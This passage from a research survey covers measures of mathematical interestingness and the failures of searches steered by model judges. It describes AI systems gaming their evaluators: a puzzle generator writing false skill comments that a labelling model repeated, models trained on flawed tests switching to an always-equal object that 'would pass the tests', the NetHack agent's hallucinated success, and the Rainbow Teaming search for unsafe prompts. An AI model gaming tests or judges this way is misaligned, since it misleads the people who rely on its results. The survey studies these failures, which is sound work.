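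The judge's lead on the lists does not seem to come from remembering famous statements. The lead was about as large on the undergraduate curriculum as on the lists of landmarks, and it disappeared on named theorems, which are famous almost by definition. Gangloff concludes that the judge has learned the canon, meaning the results that people teach and survey. No measurement of the theorem itself can provide that information.

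The table also gives some support to the compression accounts. The best single feature in the table was the length of the longest chain of results beneath a theorem, which ranks theorems almost exactly as unwrapped length does (rank correlation 0.96). Later use, the approximation that Bengio and Whitammer suggested, did worst and added nothing to the other features. A dull lemma that thousands of proofs need may compress the library very well without anyone wanting to highlight it.

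Even with an AUROC of 0.8, a mathematician reading the ranking from the top would have to discard many ordinary theorems, because only about 1.4% of the theorems are main results. In a subfield of 10,000 theorems, about 135 would be main results, and with an AUROC of 0.813 the average one would rank below some 1,800 ordinary theorems.

### Whose taste the weights capture

Gangloff also fitted one set of weights to all three records together, to see how much each record loses when it has to use shared weights. If A_shared and A_own are the AUROC values with the shared weights and with the record's own, the share of the signal that survives is

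s = (A_shared − ½) / (A_own − ½).

This ratio is (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5), or 91%, for main results, 99% for curated lists and 98% for named theorems. The shared weights favour theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements, rest on a deep chain of results and draw on several subfields. They also favour results that differ from earlier ones.

These percentages cover only the part of taste that the features can express. No feature measures elegance, for example, so if some mathematicians love elegant proofs and others don't care, their disagreement looks like noise. The shared weights were also fitted partly to each record they were tested on. Agreement is still substantial in a stricter test, which applies weights fitted to one record to a different record. By the same formula, weights from the curated lists keep about 84% of the signal for main results, and weights from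 the named theorems keep about 73%.

Separate weights for each subfield did no better than pooled ones, so algebraists and probabilists do not seem to have different preferences, at least on these features. Individual authors have small, stable preferences. When Gangloff split an author's papers in half and estimated the author's departures from the common weights in each half, the two estimates correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from the same category.

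Mathlib's weights also carry over to some other communities. On the "100 theorems" list of Metamath, another formal library, they scored 0.769, close to the 0.778 scored by weights fitted to Metamath itself. On Metamath results with descriptive names, such as "commutative law", Mathlib's weights scored 0.416, worse than guessing, because they reward depth and people name these laws for being basic.

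Human choices were much harder to predict in ordinary research papers than in Mathlib. Gangloff studied 20,144 papers from 2010 to 2018 and counted a result as selected if it was stated in the paper's introduction. Features of the statement scored 0.529, barely above chance, while features of the proof scored 0.626 and the judge scored 0.669. Informal proofs leave most of their dependencies unstated, so the features that worked best in Mathlib are missing or incomplete. The comparison is also stricter, because a paper's main theorem is compared with the other results in the same paper, whereas a Mathlib theorem is compared with every lemma in its subfield.

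These papers might have been in the judge's training data, so Gangloff repeated the test on 1,418 papers posted after the models' release. The judge scored 0.702 on them, compared with 0.674 on older papers from the same categories, so memorization does not account for its success.

### The real theorem among its variants

An open-ended system produces many versions of the same idea, so it has to pick out the most interesting version as well as tell a main result from a lemma. Gangloff tested this by having a language model write variants of theorems that people had singled out. The variants included special cases, weaker or more general versions, and trivial changes. Lean checked that each variant made sense and differed from the original, and an automatic prover confirmed that it was true. This left 1,467 groups, typically with six candidates each, and the task was to rank the original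 theorem first.

With all features, the model succeeded in 55% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing. Almost all of that success came from one kind of feature, which measured how well a language model predicts the statement from the text before it in the file. But people write that text to lead up to the theorem, so the real theorem looks predictable whether or not it is interesting. An agent with a new result would have no such text to consult.

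Once Gangloff removed these features, the success rate fell to 33%, compared with 34% for the judge. Even the remaining advantage over guessing may be an artefact of how the variants were made. Gangloff refitted the weights with one type of variant left out, removed the features that most directly reveal how a variant was made, and tested the weights on pairs of a real theorem and a variant of the missing type. The real theorem scored higher in 55% of pairs with a weaker version and 56% with a more general one, where guessing gives 50%. It scored higher in only 16% of pairs with a special case, because the weights had been fitted to patterns in how the model wrote the variants.

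Measures that agree well with mathematicians across a whole library barely distinguish a good theorem from a pointless restatement of it, which is directly relevant to the trivial-variation test.

### Searching for a measure

Gangloff fitted the weights to human choices but picked the features by hand. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to search for the whole measure. In its environment, FERMAT, an agent starts with a few definitions and applies rules that produce new definitions and conjectures. It can send the conjectures to an automatic prover. For example, applying the rule "there exists a z" to the relation y = x × z produces "x divides y". The measure is a Python program that scores each concept, and the agent uses the scores to decide what to develop next.

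In FERMAT, the agent earned one point for each item it produced from a fixed list. The number theory list had 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. A second list had 67 items about a finite field, a number system with only 27 elements. A measure therefore scores well in FERMAT if it leads the agent to rediscover known mathematics.

Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, repeatedly rewrite the best-scoring programs. Their method, EvoAbstract, also extracts useful subroutines from these programs and offers them to the model for reuse, which the earlier method FunSearch does not do. The team compared the evolved programs with hand-written measures from HR, a mathematical discovery program from around 2000. The table gives the average number of listed items found per one-minute run.

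| Measure | Start: zero, successor, equality | Start: basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR: novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| HR: applicability | 4.95 | 5.71 | 2.89 |
| HR: comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 programs | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| FunSearch, best program | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract, best program | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

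The best hand-written measure, comprehensibility, is one divided by the number of steps needed to construct a concept. Starting from basic arithmetic, the evolved programs found almost three times as many items as it did. Starting from zero, successor and equality, their advantage was small. The subroutines made little clear difference, since EvoAbstract's results from basic arithmetic varied widely over its four runs. (HR's novelty measure may have had an unfair test. As the paper prints the formula, it gives the highest score to concepts that duplicate many others.)

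With the evolved measures, the agent built addition, multiplication and divisibility from the successor function, and reached powers and prime numbers from basic arithmetic. The measures were programs that combined several simple signals, such as the balance between examples and counterexamples of a concept, how unusual the concept was, and how many different rules were used to make it. The best ones scored equality too highly, which filled the theory with redundant statements, and the agent found few of the conjectures on the list.

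A search can produce measures that beat hand-written rules at rediscovering textbook material. But even the best programs found only about 24 of the 180 items, and Tsoukalas and colleagues compared the measures on the same lists that had guided the search. A stronger test would be to evolve a measure on number theory and then apply it, unchanged, to a field that was not used in the search.

### Ratings of problems and research ideas

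Mathlib's records show what people chose, but not why or how strongly they felt. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 online participants with some college mathematics to rate competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty, and gave the same task to 12 language models.

The study reports R², the share of the variation in one set of average ratings that the other set accounts for. R² ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 between people and models and was 0.72 between two random halves of the human group, so the best models predicted the average rating about as well as another group of people would. However, the study used only 18 problems, and one of them, "What is 28 + 13?", was included to check the raters. Easy agreement on such an item can raise the correlation.

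The models resembled people less in other respects. The R² between ratings of interest and difficulty averaged 0.47 for individual people but was 0.9 or more for reasoning models, which seemed to equate difficulty with interest. Most models also failed to reproduce the range of human opinion. Ratings from one half of the people would have to shift by 9.5 points on average to match those from the other half. The closest single model's ratings would have to shift by 12.4 points to match people's, and those of GPT-5 and o3 by more than 21. Pooling the ratings of four models reduced the shift to about 9 points, which suggests that a panel of different models represents a group of people better than one model does.

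Mishra and colleagues also asked 48 participants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how much qualities such as an elegant statement add to a problem's interest. The participants' answers covered the whole scale for every quality. Most models gave only one or two of the possible answers, even when asked 50 times.

The largest early study on research ideas is *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024). Gu and Krenn used GPT-4 to write over 4,400 proposals for joint projects, and more than 100 research group leaders of the Max Planck Society each rated proposals tailored to their own work. The average rating was 2.40 out of 5 and the most common was 1, but about a quarter of the proposals received a 4 or 5.

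Some prompts included a pair of scientific concepts from a network built from 58 million papers, but the resulting ideas were no more interesting than those GPT-4 produced from only the titles of the researchers' papers. Pairs that a model expected to attract many citations, an obvious proxy for interest, did slightly worse than random pairs, though the difference was weak. Predicting the leaders' ratings worked somewhat better. Gangloff reports AUROC values of about 0.67 for GPT-4o, which was not trained on the ratings, and 0.64 for a network that was, though the network was more accurate at the top of its ranking.

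### Choices nobody has made yet

Gangloff points out that recent AI successes in mathematics, such as an OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in 2026, answered questions that people had already asked. An open-ended system would also have to choose the questions, and the record of past choices is a weaker guide to doing that.

Every theorem in Mathlib, including those nobody singled out, was one that somebody thought worth writing down. Finding the main results among them tests whether a measure can pick the best from a set of useful theorems. It does not test whether the measure can reject statements no mathematician would bother to write, which may be most of what a machine produces. The variants come closest to testing this, and both the features and the judge did poorly on them.

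Mishra and colleagues found a similar drop when models wrote the problems. After the researchers removed invalid problems, new participants rated the rest about 60 out of 100 on average, whichever model had written them. But the judge that agreed best with people reached a correlation of only 0.336 (R² of about 0.11), which was not statistically significant. The models that agreed best with people on human-written problems were no better at judging the new ones. Problems written by people and by models also differ measurably in content, so a judge's success on one kind may not carry over to the other.

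The record also reflects the habits of the people who made it. A famous author's theorem is more likely to get a name, and a curriculum favours results that are easy to teach. Gangloff's evaluators mostly share a mathematical education, so they may agree because they were taught to value the same things. FERMAT has a stricter limit, because it gives no credit to a concept missing from the textbook, whether that concept is a vacuous remark about equality or the start of a new field.

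Predicting later choices is a better test, and Gangloff tried it in two ways. Starting from Mathlib's curated lists at four past dates, Gangloff predicted later additions with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85 using the features and 0.85 to 0.89 using the judge, though most of the additions were long-famous classical theorems. For research papers, Gangloff tested how well the measures predicted which numbered results later authors cited. The features and the judge together scored 0.601, lower than the 0.625 from checking only whether a result was a theorem or a lemma and whether it appeared in the introduction.

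New concepts are the hardest case. Mathlib's contributors mark main definitions as well as main theorems. The features predicted the main definitions with an AUROC of 0.609, and the judge with 0.549. Later use was a better predictor, at 0.677, although it had not helped with theorems. But later use was hard to foresee, and for 7,577 definitions that existed in July 2024, the features did not improve a forecast based on how much each was already used. Gangloff suggests that an agent should keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by what it helps to prove. This seems sensible, but the agent would have to do much of the work before it could tell whether that work was worthwhile.

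## What happens when a search is steered by a model judge

A search is a harder test for a judge than a fixed set of theorems. Suppose a judge mistakenly gives top marks to one worthless item in 10,000. A test set of 1,000 items will probably not contain such an item. A search that tries a million candidates will find about a hundred of them and keep them all, because it keeps whatever scores highest. (These figures are invented.)

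A search steered by a judge can go wrong in at least three ways. It can find items that the judge rates highly by mistake. It can find a few kinds of item that the judge correctly rates highly, and then produce little else. Or the judge can work as intended while the search exploits another part of the system, such as the program that checks whether a task is complete. A better judge would help with the first problem, but might not help with the second and could make the third worse.

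### Pictures that only a classifier could recognise

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran an early search steered by a model judge. Their main judge was an image classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "starfish" and "baseball". For any picture, it gave each class a confidence score, and the scores added up to 100%. The search was a version of MAP-Elites with one cell for each of the classifier's classes, and the measure of quality in each cell was the classifier's confidence in that class.

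One version of the search started from random noise and changed individual pixels. The other evolved small networks like Picbreeder's, which tend to produce symmetry and repetition. The researchers also tried both versions on a classifier of handwritten digits.

| Judge | What the search changed | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digit classifier | Small networks | 200 | 99.99% |
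| Photograph classifier | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Photograph classifier | Small networks | 5,000 | 88.11% |

People saw only static or abstract patterns in most of these pictures. For 45 classes, even the least successful search found near-static images that the classifier assigned to the class with at least 99% confidence. This is a version of the noise test. The classifier would presumably not give most static a high score, but a search can find static that gets one.

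Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures, but they got pictures containing fragments of the right object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, or orange on blue for a starfish. Many pictures repeated the same fragment, and removing some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly. The researchers' leading explanation is that a classifier learns only what separates one class from the others. It estimates the probability of a class given a picture, but not the probability that such a picture would occur. A model that estimated both could lower its confidence in pictures unlike any photograph. An open-ended system could not just copy this remedy, because it is meant to find things unlike those it has already seen.

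The researchers entered some of the pictures in a selective competition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum, which accepted and displayed them. A companion project, the Innovation Engine, deliberately used the same combination of an evolutionary algorithm to produce variations and a trained network to choose among them in place of people. Later work extended the method to recognisable objects for 3D printing, using a network trained only on flat images. A picture can be good even if it is a poor likeness of a starfish, so whether the judge has failed depends on what the judge is used for.

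### Puzzles with false labels

A language model can read both an item and a description of it, so a search can also mislead the model through the description. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) presents ACES, a system that invents programming puzzles. Each puzzle is a short program that checks an answer, and solving it means writing a second program whose output passes the check.

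ACES measures difficulty by experiment. A language model attempts each puzzle 50 times, and if its success rate is s, the puzzle scores

F = 100(1 − s).

A puzzle solved in 5 of the 50 attempts scores 90. ACES discards any puzzle the model never solves, since it may be impossible.

ACES, however, relies on a judge for diversity. A labelling model lists which of 20 skills, such as recursion, each puzzle requires, and each combination of skills has its own cell in the archive. ACES picks a combination at random, often one with no puzzles yet. It then shows a generating model three puzzles from nearby cells and prompts it to write a new one that needs the chosen skills.

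In preliminary experiments, the generating model often wrote simple, generic puzzles and claimed in added text that they required the requested skills. According to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, the model wrote comments above the code listing skills such as tree traversal, but the code did something simple and unrelated. The labelling model repeated the claims in the comments, so the archive filled up and looked diverse.

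The error also reinforced itself. Puzzles with false labels landed in rare cells, so ACES chose them more often as examples, and the next puzzles imitated their descriptions. Selection is enough to explain this, as with EURISKO's heuristic H59, because ACES never retrained the generating model and changed only the examples in its prompt.

The fix was to hide the generator's claims from the labelling model. In the account by Dharna and colleagues, the labelling model then saw only the code. The ACES paper describes a slightly different arrangement, in which a language model is prompted separately to describe the finished puzzle, without being given the generator's target skills. The labelling model then receives the puzzle, a solution and this description. Neither account includes an estimate of how much the change reduced false labels.

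In one of two checks on the repaired system, Pourcel and colleagues labelled 60 puzzles by hand. About 71% of the labelling model's tags matched theirs, and it found 75% of the tags they had assigned. Because a puzzle's cell depends on all its tags, a single error can misplace it. If errors were independent, a puzzle with three tags would have all three right only about 36% of the time.

The second check in the ACES paper is more convincing. It measured how varied the puzzles were using representations from models that had played no part in ACES's search, and ACES still produced more variety than the methods it was compared with. A rival method that had maximised variety in one of these representations did well on that measure but not on the others.

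The difficulty score also has a loophole, although Pourcel and colleagues never saw the generator use it. A puzzle could accept answers at random one time in 50, whatever they were. There would be a 64% chance that at least one of 50 attempts passed, and if exactly one did, the puzzle would score 98. It would be a purely manufactured puzzle, very hard but with nothing to learn from it.

A search can also fool a judge without any false description. Rainbow Teaming, another project in *AI Finds A Way*, used MAP-Elites to find prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. The search kept the prompts whose answers a classifier rated most likely to be unsafe. It drifted towards text so strange that the classifier began to mark safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that did not work. The team then switched to a judge that compares candidates with each other instead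 of scoring them one by one. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, says this judge was harder to fool, but Dharna and colleagues give no figures. The change may help because a strange prompt must now beat another candidate directly, so an inflated score is not enough.

### A judge's favourites

A model judge can score every item correctly and still steer a search toward a repetitive collection. Dharna and colleagues retell an incident at OpenAI, where Paul Christiano's team accidentally trained a language model too hard against a model that scored how positive a text was. The language model began to turn every story into a wedding party. In at least one case it ended the story, inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding. Weddings are positive, so the high scores were not mistakes. Christiano's explanation is that a weak scoring model is more confident about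 weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding is always the safest way to a high score.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* measures this kind of collapse by replaying Picbreeder with a vision-language model as the user. In each session, the model saw 100 pictures from the shared archive and either continued from one of them or started from scratch. It then chose parents from 15 pictures at a time and published one picture after 20 generations. In separate calls, the model rated the published pictures from 1 to 5, and the top-rated ones appeared among the 100 shown in later sessions. Each setting had six runs of 2,000 sessions, each with a different random seed.

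The results were compared with the archive that people had made, but the conditions differed slightly. The model was instructed to evolve images that resemble familiar objects, whereas people could follow their own taste.

The comparison uses four measures. Recall reflects how closely the best match in the archive resembles each of 1,824 named objects. Coverage describes how spread out an archive is. To calculate it, a program picks 100 representative pictures c₁, …, c₁₀₀ that are far apart, then finds the distance from the worst-represented picture x to its nearest representative:

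r = max_x minᵢ d(x, cᵢ).

A large archive of near-copies has a small r. Visual coverage measures distances between the pictures, and semantic coverage measures distances between their model-written captions. Tree balance is higher when users continue from many different pictures instead of returning to a few.

| Who chose the pictures | Recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
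|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model, with a quarter of selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Model, with the full history of its session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| Model, with 10 personas | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| Model, with 1,000 personas | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

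Without added noise, the model's archives were barely more varied than those produced by random choice. They typically contained dozens of trivial variations on the same few shapes, such as foxes and fishbones. A model told to look for recognisable objects therefore did badly on the trivial-variation test. In early trials, when the researchers let the model publish at any time, it published nearly identical pictures in quick succession, even after they warned it not to.

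Forgetting may explain some of this, because the model was normally given only the current step and the one before. But more memory did not reliably help. When the model was given ten earlier steps, several runs filled with near-photorealistic soda cans seen from above. When it was given the full session and told to explain how its picture differed from those already published, semantic coverage hardly changed, and visual coverage and recall fell.

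The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model used in the main experiments, and its searches kept returning to mushroom-like shapes. Searches steered by two smaller open models ended in pure noise.

The low tree balance shows that the model also kept choosing the same pictures to continue from. In one setting, every selection within a session was random, so the model only chose the starting pictures and rated the results. Tree balance was still 0.275, about half the figure for entirely random choice. Random selection within sessions can make pictures look more varied, but most still descend from the same few ancestors.

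The researchers think people also make bigger leaps than the model does. One human lineage went from a face to an eye, then a frog and a car. A similar lineage from the model reached its car through an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. These are single examples, and the numbers do not directly measure the size of the leaps.

The averaging method matters a great deal in such a comparison. The researchers also tried a score that measures how well each picture matches its closest object name. An agent can raise that score by repeatedly publishing one good picture of a skull. Recall instead measures how well each object name matches its closest picture, so a second skull adds almost nothing.

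### A thousand personas

Adding random choices raised coverage but made pictures less sharp, and recall fell once half or more of the steps were random. The researchers therefore also tried giving the model different personalities. A language model wrote 1,000 short descriptions, such as "You are searching for a visual representation of 'jealousy'", and each session began with one of them.

Using ten personas did not improve coverage. They seem to have divided the archive among themselves, since each could usually find its own earlier work among the 100 pictures on offer. One persona, searching for the red of terracotta clay, produced many nearly identical red swatches. With 1,000 personas, each rarely saw its own work in a session, so it usually had to start from a picture made to suit another persona's taste. Coverage and tree balance both rose, and semantic coverage reached 0.734, slightly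 above the human figure of 0.730.

That does not show that the model matched people. The 0.734 has a standard error of 0.013, more than three times the difference, and visual coverage remained below the human level. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had chosen the pictures, also wrote the captions. If it misinterpreted a picture during selection, it could easily make the same error in the caption.

In archives with many personas, 10% to 20% of the images (200 to 400 in an archive of 2,000) were dense, mostly grey patterns that nobody could interpret. Other settings produced almost none. Coverage depends on only 100 representatives, so a few hundred patterns with widely scattered captions could determine the score by themselves.

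The researchers compare these patterns to adversarial attacks, which are inputs that mislead a model, as the fooling images did. They suspect that many agents gradually shaped the same image until it matched several unrelated preferences at once. They did not test this, but they suggest captioning each image repeatedly to see whether the captions agree.

A more ordinary explanation is that a model may publish a noisy pattern because its persona tells it to like such patterns. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* prints a sample of 40 personas, and about half a dozen ask for things like fractals, errors on magnetic tape or "the aesthetic of bad analog TV reception". If the model is following instructions like these, the problem is the tastes the researchers gave it, not that the judge was fooled.

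### A hallucinated success

In one case, from the 1987 dungeon game NetHack, the loophole was outside the judge. According to Dharna and colleagues, a method called Motif turned a language model's judgments of what looks like progress in the game into a reward model. The researchers used its output to train an agent by reinforcement learning. One task was to find the Oracle, a character located somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. The agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts, far more than earlier methods.

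The researchers found that the agent stayed on the first level, where it hunted, killed and ate a monster called a yellow mould. In NetHack this causes hallucinations, which make every monster change its appearance at random. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the environment recorded a success.

The environment's own check failed here, because it accepted the appearance of the Oracle as proof of the real one. The account does not suggest that the agent had fooled the reward model derived from the language model. If anything, that reward worked too well, since earlier algorithms had never found this loophole, and the Motif team speculates that better-guided exploration led the agent to rarer parts of the game. Checking the Oracle's true identity would have closed the loophole, but a more accurate judge of progress would not have.

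In systems such as OMNI-EPIC, every new task comes with a new success check, which may have a new loophole. But OMNI-EPIC's robot trains on a separate reward, whereas the NetHack agent was rewarded for passing the check.

### Does a more accurate judge train better models?

One might expect that a judge which agrees more closely with good reference verdicts would also be a better guide. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested this on language models that answer medical and scientific questions. (This is a different team from the one that built OMNI.) Each question came with a list of criteria, and a judge decided whether an answer met each of them. If criterion k has weight wₖ, and zₖ is 1 when the judge says the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

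r = Σₖ wₖzₖ / Σₖ max(wₖ, 0).

During training, the model wrote eight answers to each question, and the algorithm reinforced those that scored above their average. If all eight got the same reward, the model learned nothing from that question.

The researchers compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. With the stronger of their two judges, ratings matched the reference verdicts less often than true-or-false verdicts did in all four settings. Yet models trained on the ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, probably because ratings produce fewer ties and so gave the algorithm more differences to learn from. With the weaker judge, models trained on ratings did better in only three of eight.

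The order of the judge's output also mattered. Judges that gave a verdict first and explained it afterwards produced the best-trained model in 12 of 16 settings. The largest improvement over explaining first was a rise in test score from 0.302 to 0.346, but many of the other differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then give a verdict to match it.

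These results count against choosing a judge only by how well it agrees with people on a fixed set, at least when it will steer a search. But the evidence is indirect. The experiment used small models, and its criteria were fixed in advance, whereas a judge of interestingness has no such criteria. A larger language model, not people, gave the final grades and also helped produce the reference verdicts. If it made the same errors as the training judges, the experiment would not have revealed them.

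### Repairing the judge, or checking it

A judge that has been fooled can be retrained on whatever fooled it. Nguyen and colleagues tried this by adding a class for fooling images, retraining the classifier and running the search again. This failed with handwritten digits. After 15 rounds, when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, the search still found unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence. It worked better with photographs, where one round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers suspect this is because pictures generated by small networks are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

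Retraining had succeeded with photographs, but when the researchers showed the retrained classifier 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred on Picbreeder, it put 45 of them in the new class. It had learned to detect pictures made by small networks in general, including good ones. As a judge for a system like Picbreeder, it would have rejected most of the pictures people wanted to keep.

Patching some loopholes can also lead a model to exploit others. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) rewarded models for passing flawed software tests and found that when they closed some loopholes, the models switched to the ones that remained.

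Using several judges at once helps only partly. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the scores of three classifiers with different designs. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. The median over all classes was 65.2%, compared with 88.1% for a single classifier, though that search ran longer, for 5,000 generations.

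Keeping one judge out of the search looks more promising. When the researchers evolved images against one classifier and showed them to another of a different design, the two gave the same label only 17% to 21% of the time, so checking for disagreement would have flagged roughly four images in five. A second copy of the same design, trained from a different random start, was a much poorer check, since it agreed on about 64% of the images. Disagreement does not prove that an image is bad, because these classifiers often mislabel genuine photographs too, but it is easy to measure and a person can use it to choose which images to inspect.

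By that standard, the Picbreeder replication could have used a captioning model from another developer. ACES came closer to meeting it with a check that used representations the search had not used. A held-out judge stays useful only while the search gets no feedback from it. If researchers discard every run that fails the check and repeat the search until one passes, they select for runs that fool the held-out judge too.

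## Whether any measure can resist being optimised against

EURISKO's false credits, the secret-making device and the archives full of soda cans have little in common on the surface, but one argument covers them all. It has three premises:

1. The measure of interestingness is a proxy for what people want from the system.
2. A strong optimiser finds cases where a high score and real worth come apart.
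3. Nothing corrects the measure before most of the system's effort has gone into those cases.

If all three hold, the system ends up with high scores and little worth.

The first premise is not true of every learning system. AlphaGo was trained to win at Go, and winning was what its designers wanted. The same is true of an agent driven by compression progress only if one accepts the secret-making device as a success. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain why open-ended systems are especially exposed by separating the experimenter's ideal objective from the explicit incentives that drive the search. The two nearly coincide when someone wants an accurate classifier and can reward accuracy. In an open-ended search, the incentive is usually a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good. Biological evolution, for instance,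 produced human intelligence by favouring whatever survived and reproduced. An incentive this indirect is clearly a proxy, so most of the dispute concerns the other two premises.

### When one reward cannot mislead about another

A proxy would be harmless if raising it could never make things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π, or rule for choosing actions, under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

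J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that switching policies improves one score and worsens the other. Otherwise they are unhackable.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone.

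That safety disappears if the robot may toss a coin. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy now prefers the worse policy. (The coin is an addition to their example, but it follows from the definition.)

Their main theorem generalises this. If the robot can choose among all randomised policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The set of policies must also contain an open set, so it includes some policy and every policy close enough to it.

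The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If policies are plotted by these frequencies, those with equal reward lie on flat, parallel sheets. If the proxy's sheets are not parallel to the true reward's, some small change in policy raises one reward while lowering the other, and an open set of policies always has room for that change. The two rewards can agree everywhere only if their sheets are parallel and rise in the same direction, in which case they rank policies identically.

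Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help, because the set of those policies also contains an open set. But if the policies are limited to a finite list, and at least two of them behave differently, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

Novelty depends on the archive and learning progress depends on the learner, so neither is a function of the robot's surroundings alone. But we can count the archive and the learner as part of the state, and a real computer has finitely many states. If we do, any useful measure is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as people would.

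The theorem is weaker than it sounds because it shows only that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training will move from the better one to the worse. It also counts harmless pairs. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which could in principle earn more true reward by solving climate change but is very unlikely to stumble on that.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition, which it credits to Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference. This definition is closer to what a designer wants to know. For an open-ended system, a natural reference is random choice. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal did no better than random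 choice.

### Goodhart's law

The second premise is a version of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) explains them and considers which ones occur in its experiments.

In the regressional kind, the score is worth plus noise. If worth X and noise Z are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, a candidate with score s has an expected worth of

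E[X | s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If worth and measurement error have equal variances, a candidate that scores 4 is worth only 2 on average. A higher score still means higher expected worth, so searching harder always helps. Regressional failure alone therefore cannot produce high scores with little worth.

In extremal Goodhart, a score tracks worth among ordinary candidates but not among extreme ones. For example, a model trained on ordinary answers may learn that longer answers are better, which stops being true beyond some length. Similarly, a classifier gave labels with 99% confidence to images that looked almost like television static.

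Causal failure occurs when something else explains why the measure and worth are correlated. In Mathlib, main results tend to depend on long chains of earlier results, but an agent would not improve its theorems by padding those chains with needless lemmas.

In the adversarial kind, the optimiser deliberately manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. The models that Beigi and colleagues trained on flawed software tests came closer to doing it. In one example, a model first solved a sorting problem legitimately, but by step 40 of training it had switched to returning an object that compares as equal to anything, and treated this as a real solution. By step 140, it wrote that the object did not sort the list but would pass the tests.

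### How much optimisation is too much

Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as optimisation increases. In best-of-n selection, a model produces n candidates and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the result departs from taking a single candidate at random:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n nats.

If d is the square root of this number, the true reward, measured from its starting level, closely followed

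R(d) = d(a − bd),

where the constants a and b depend on the proxy. The slope is a − 2bd, so the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). It returns to its starting level at d = a/b, twice as far out, and then keeps falling. The table uses invented constants, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Candidates searched | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
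| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

In this example, the candidate with the highest proxy score out of 24 million is no better than one picked at random.

Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller proxies. They chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates and tested it on searches of up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which the researchers attribute mostly to less extremal failure. With reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n, the curve was d(a − b log d), which falls more gently after its peak.

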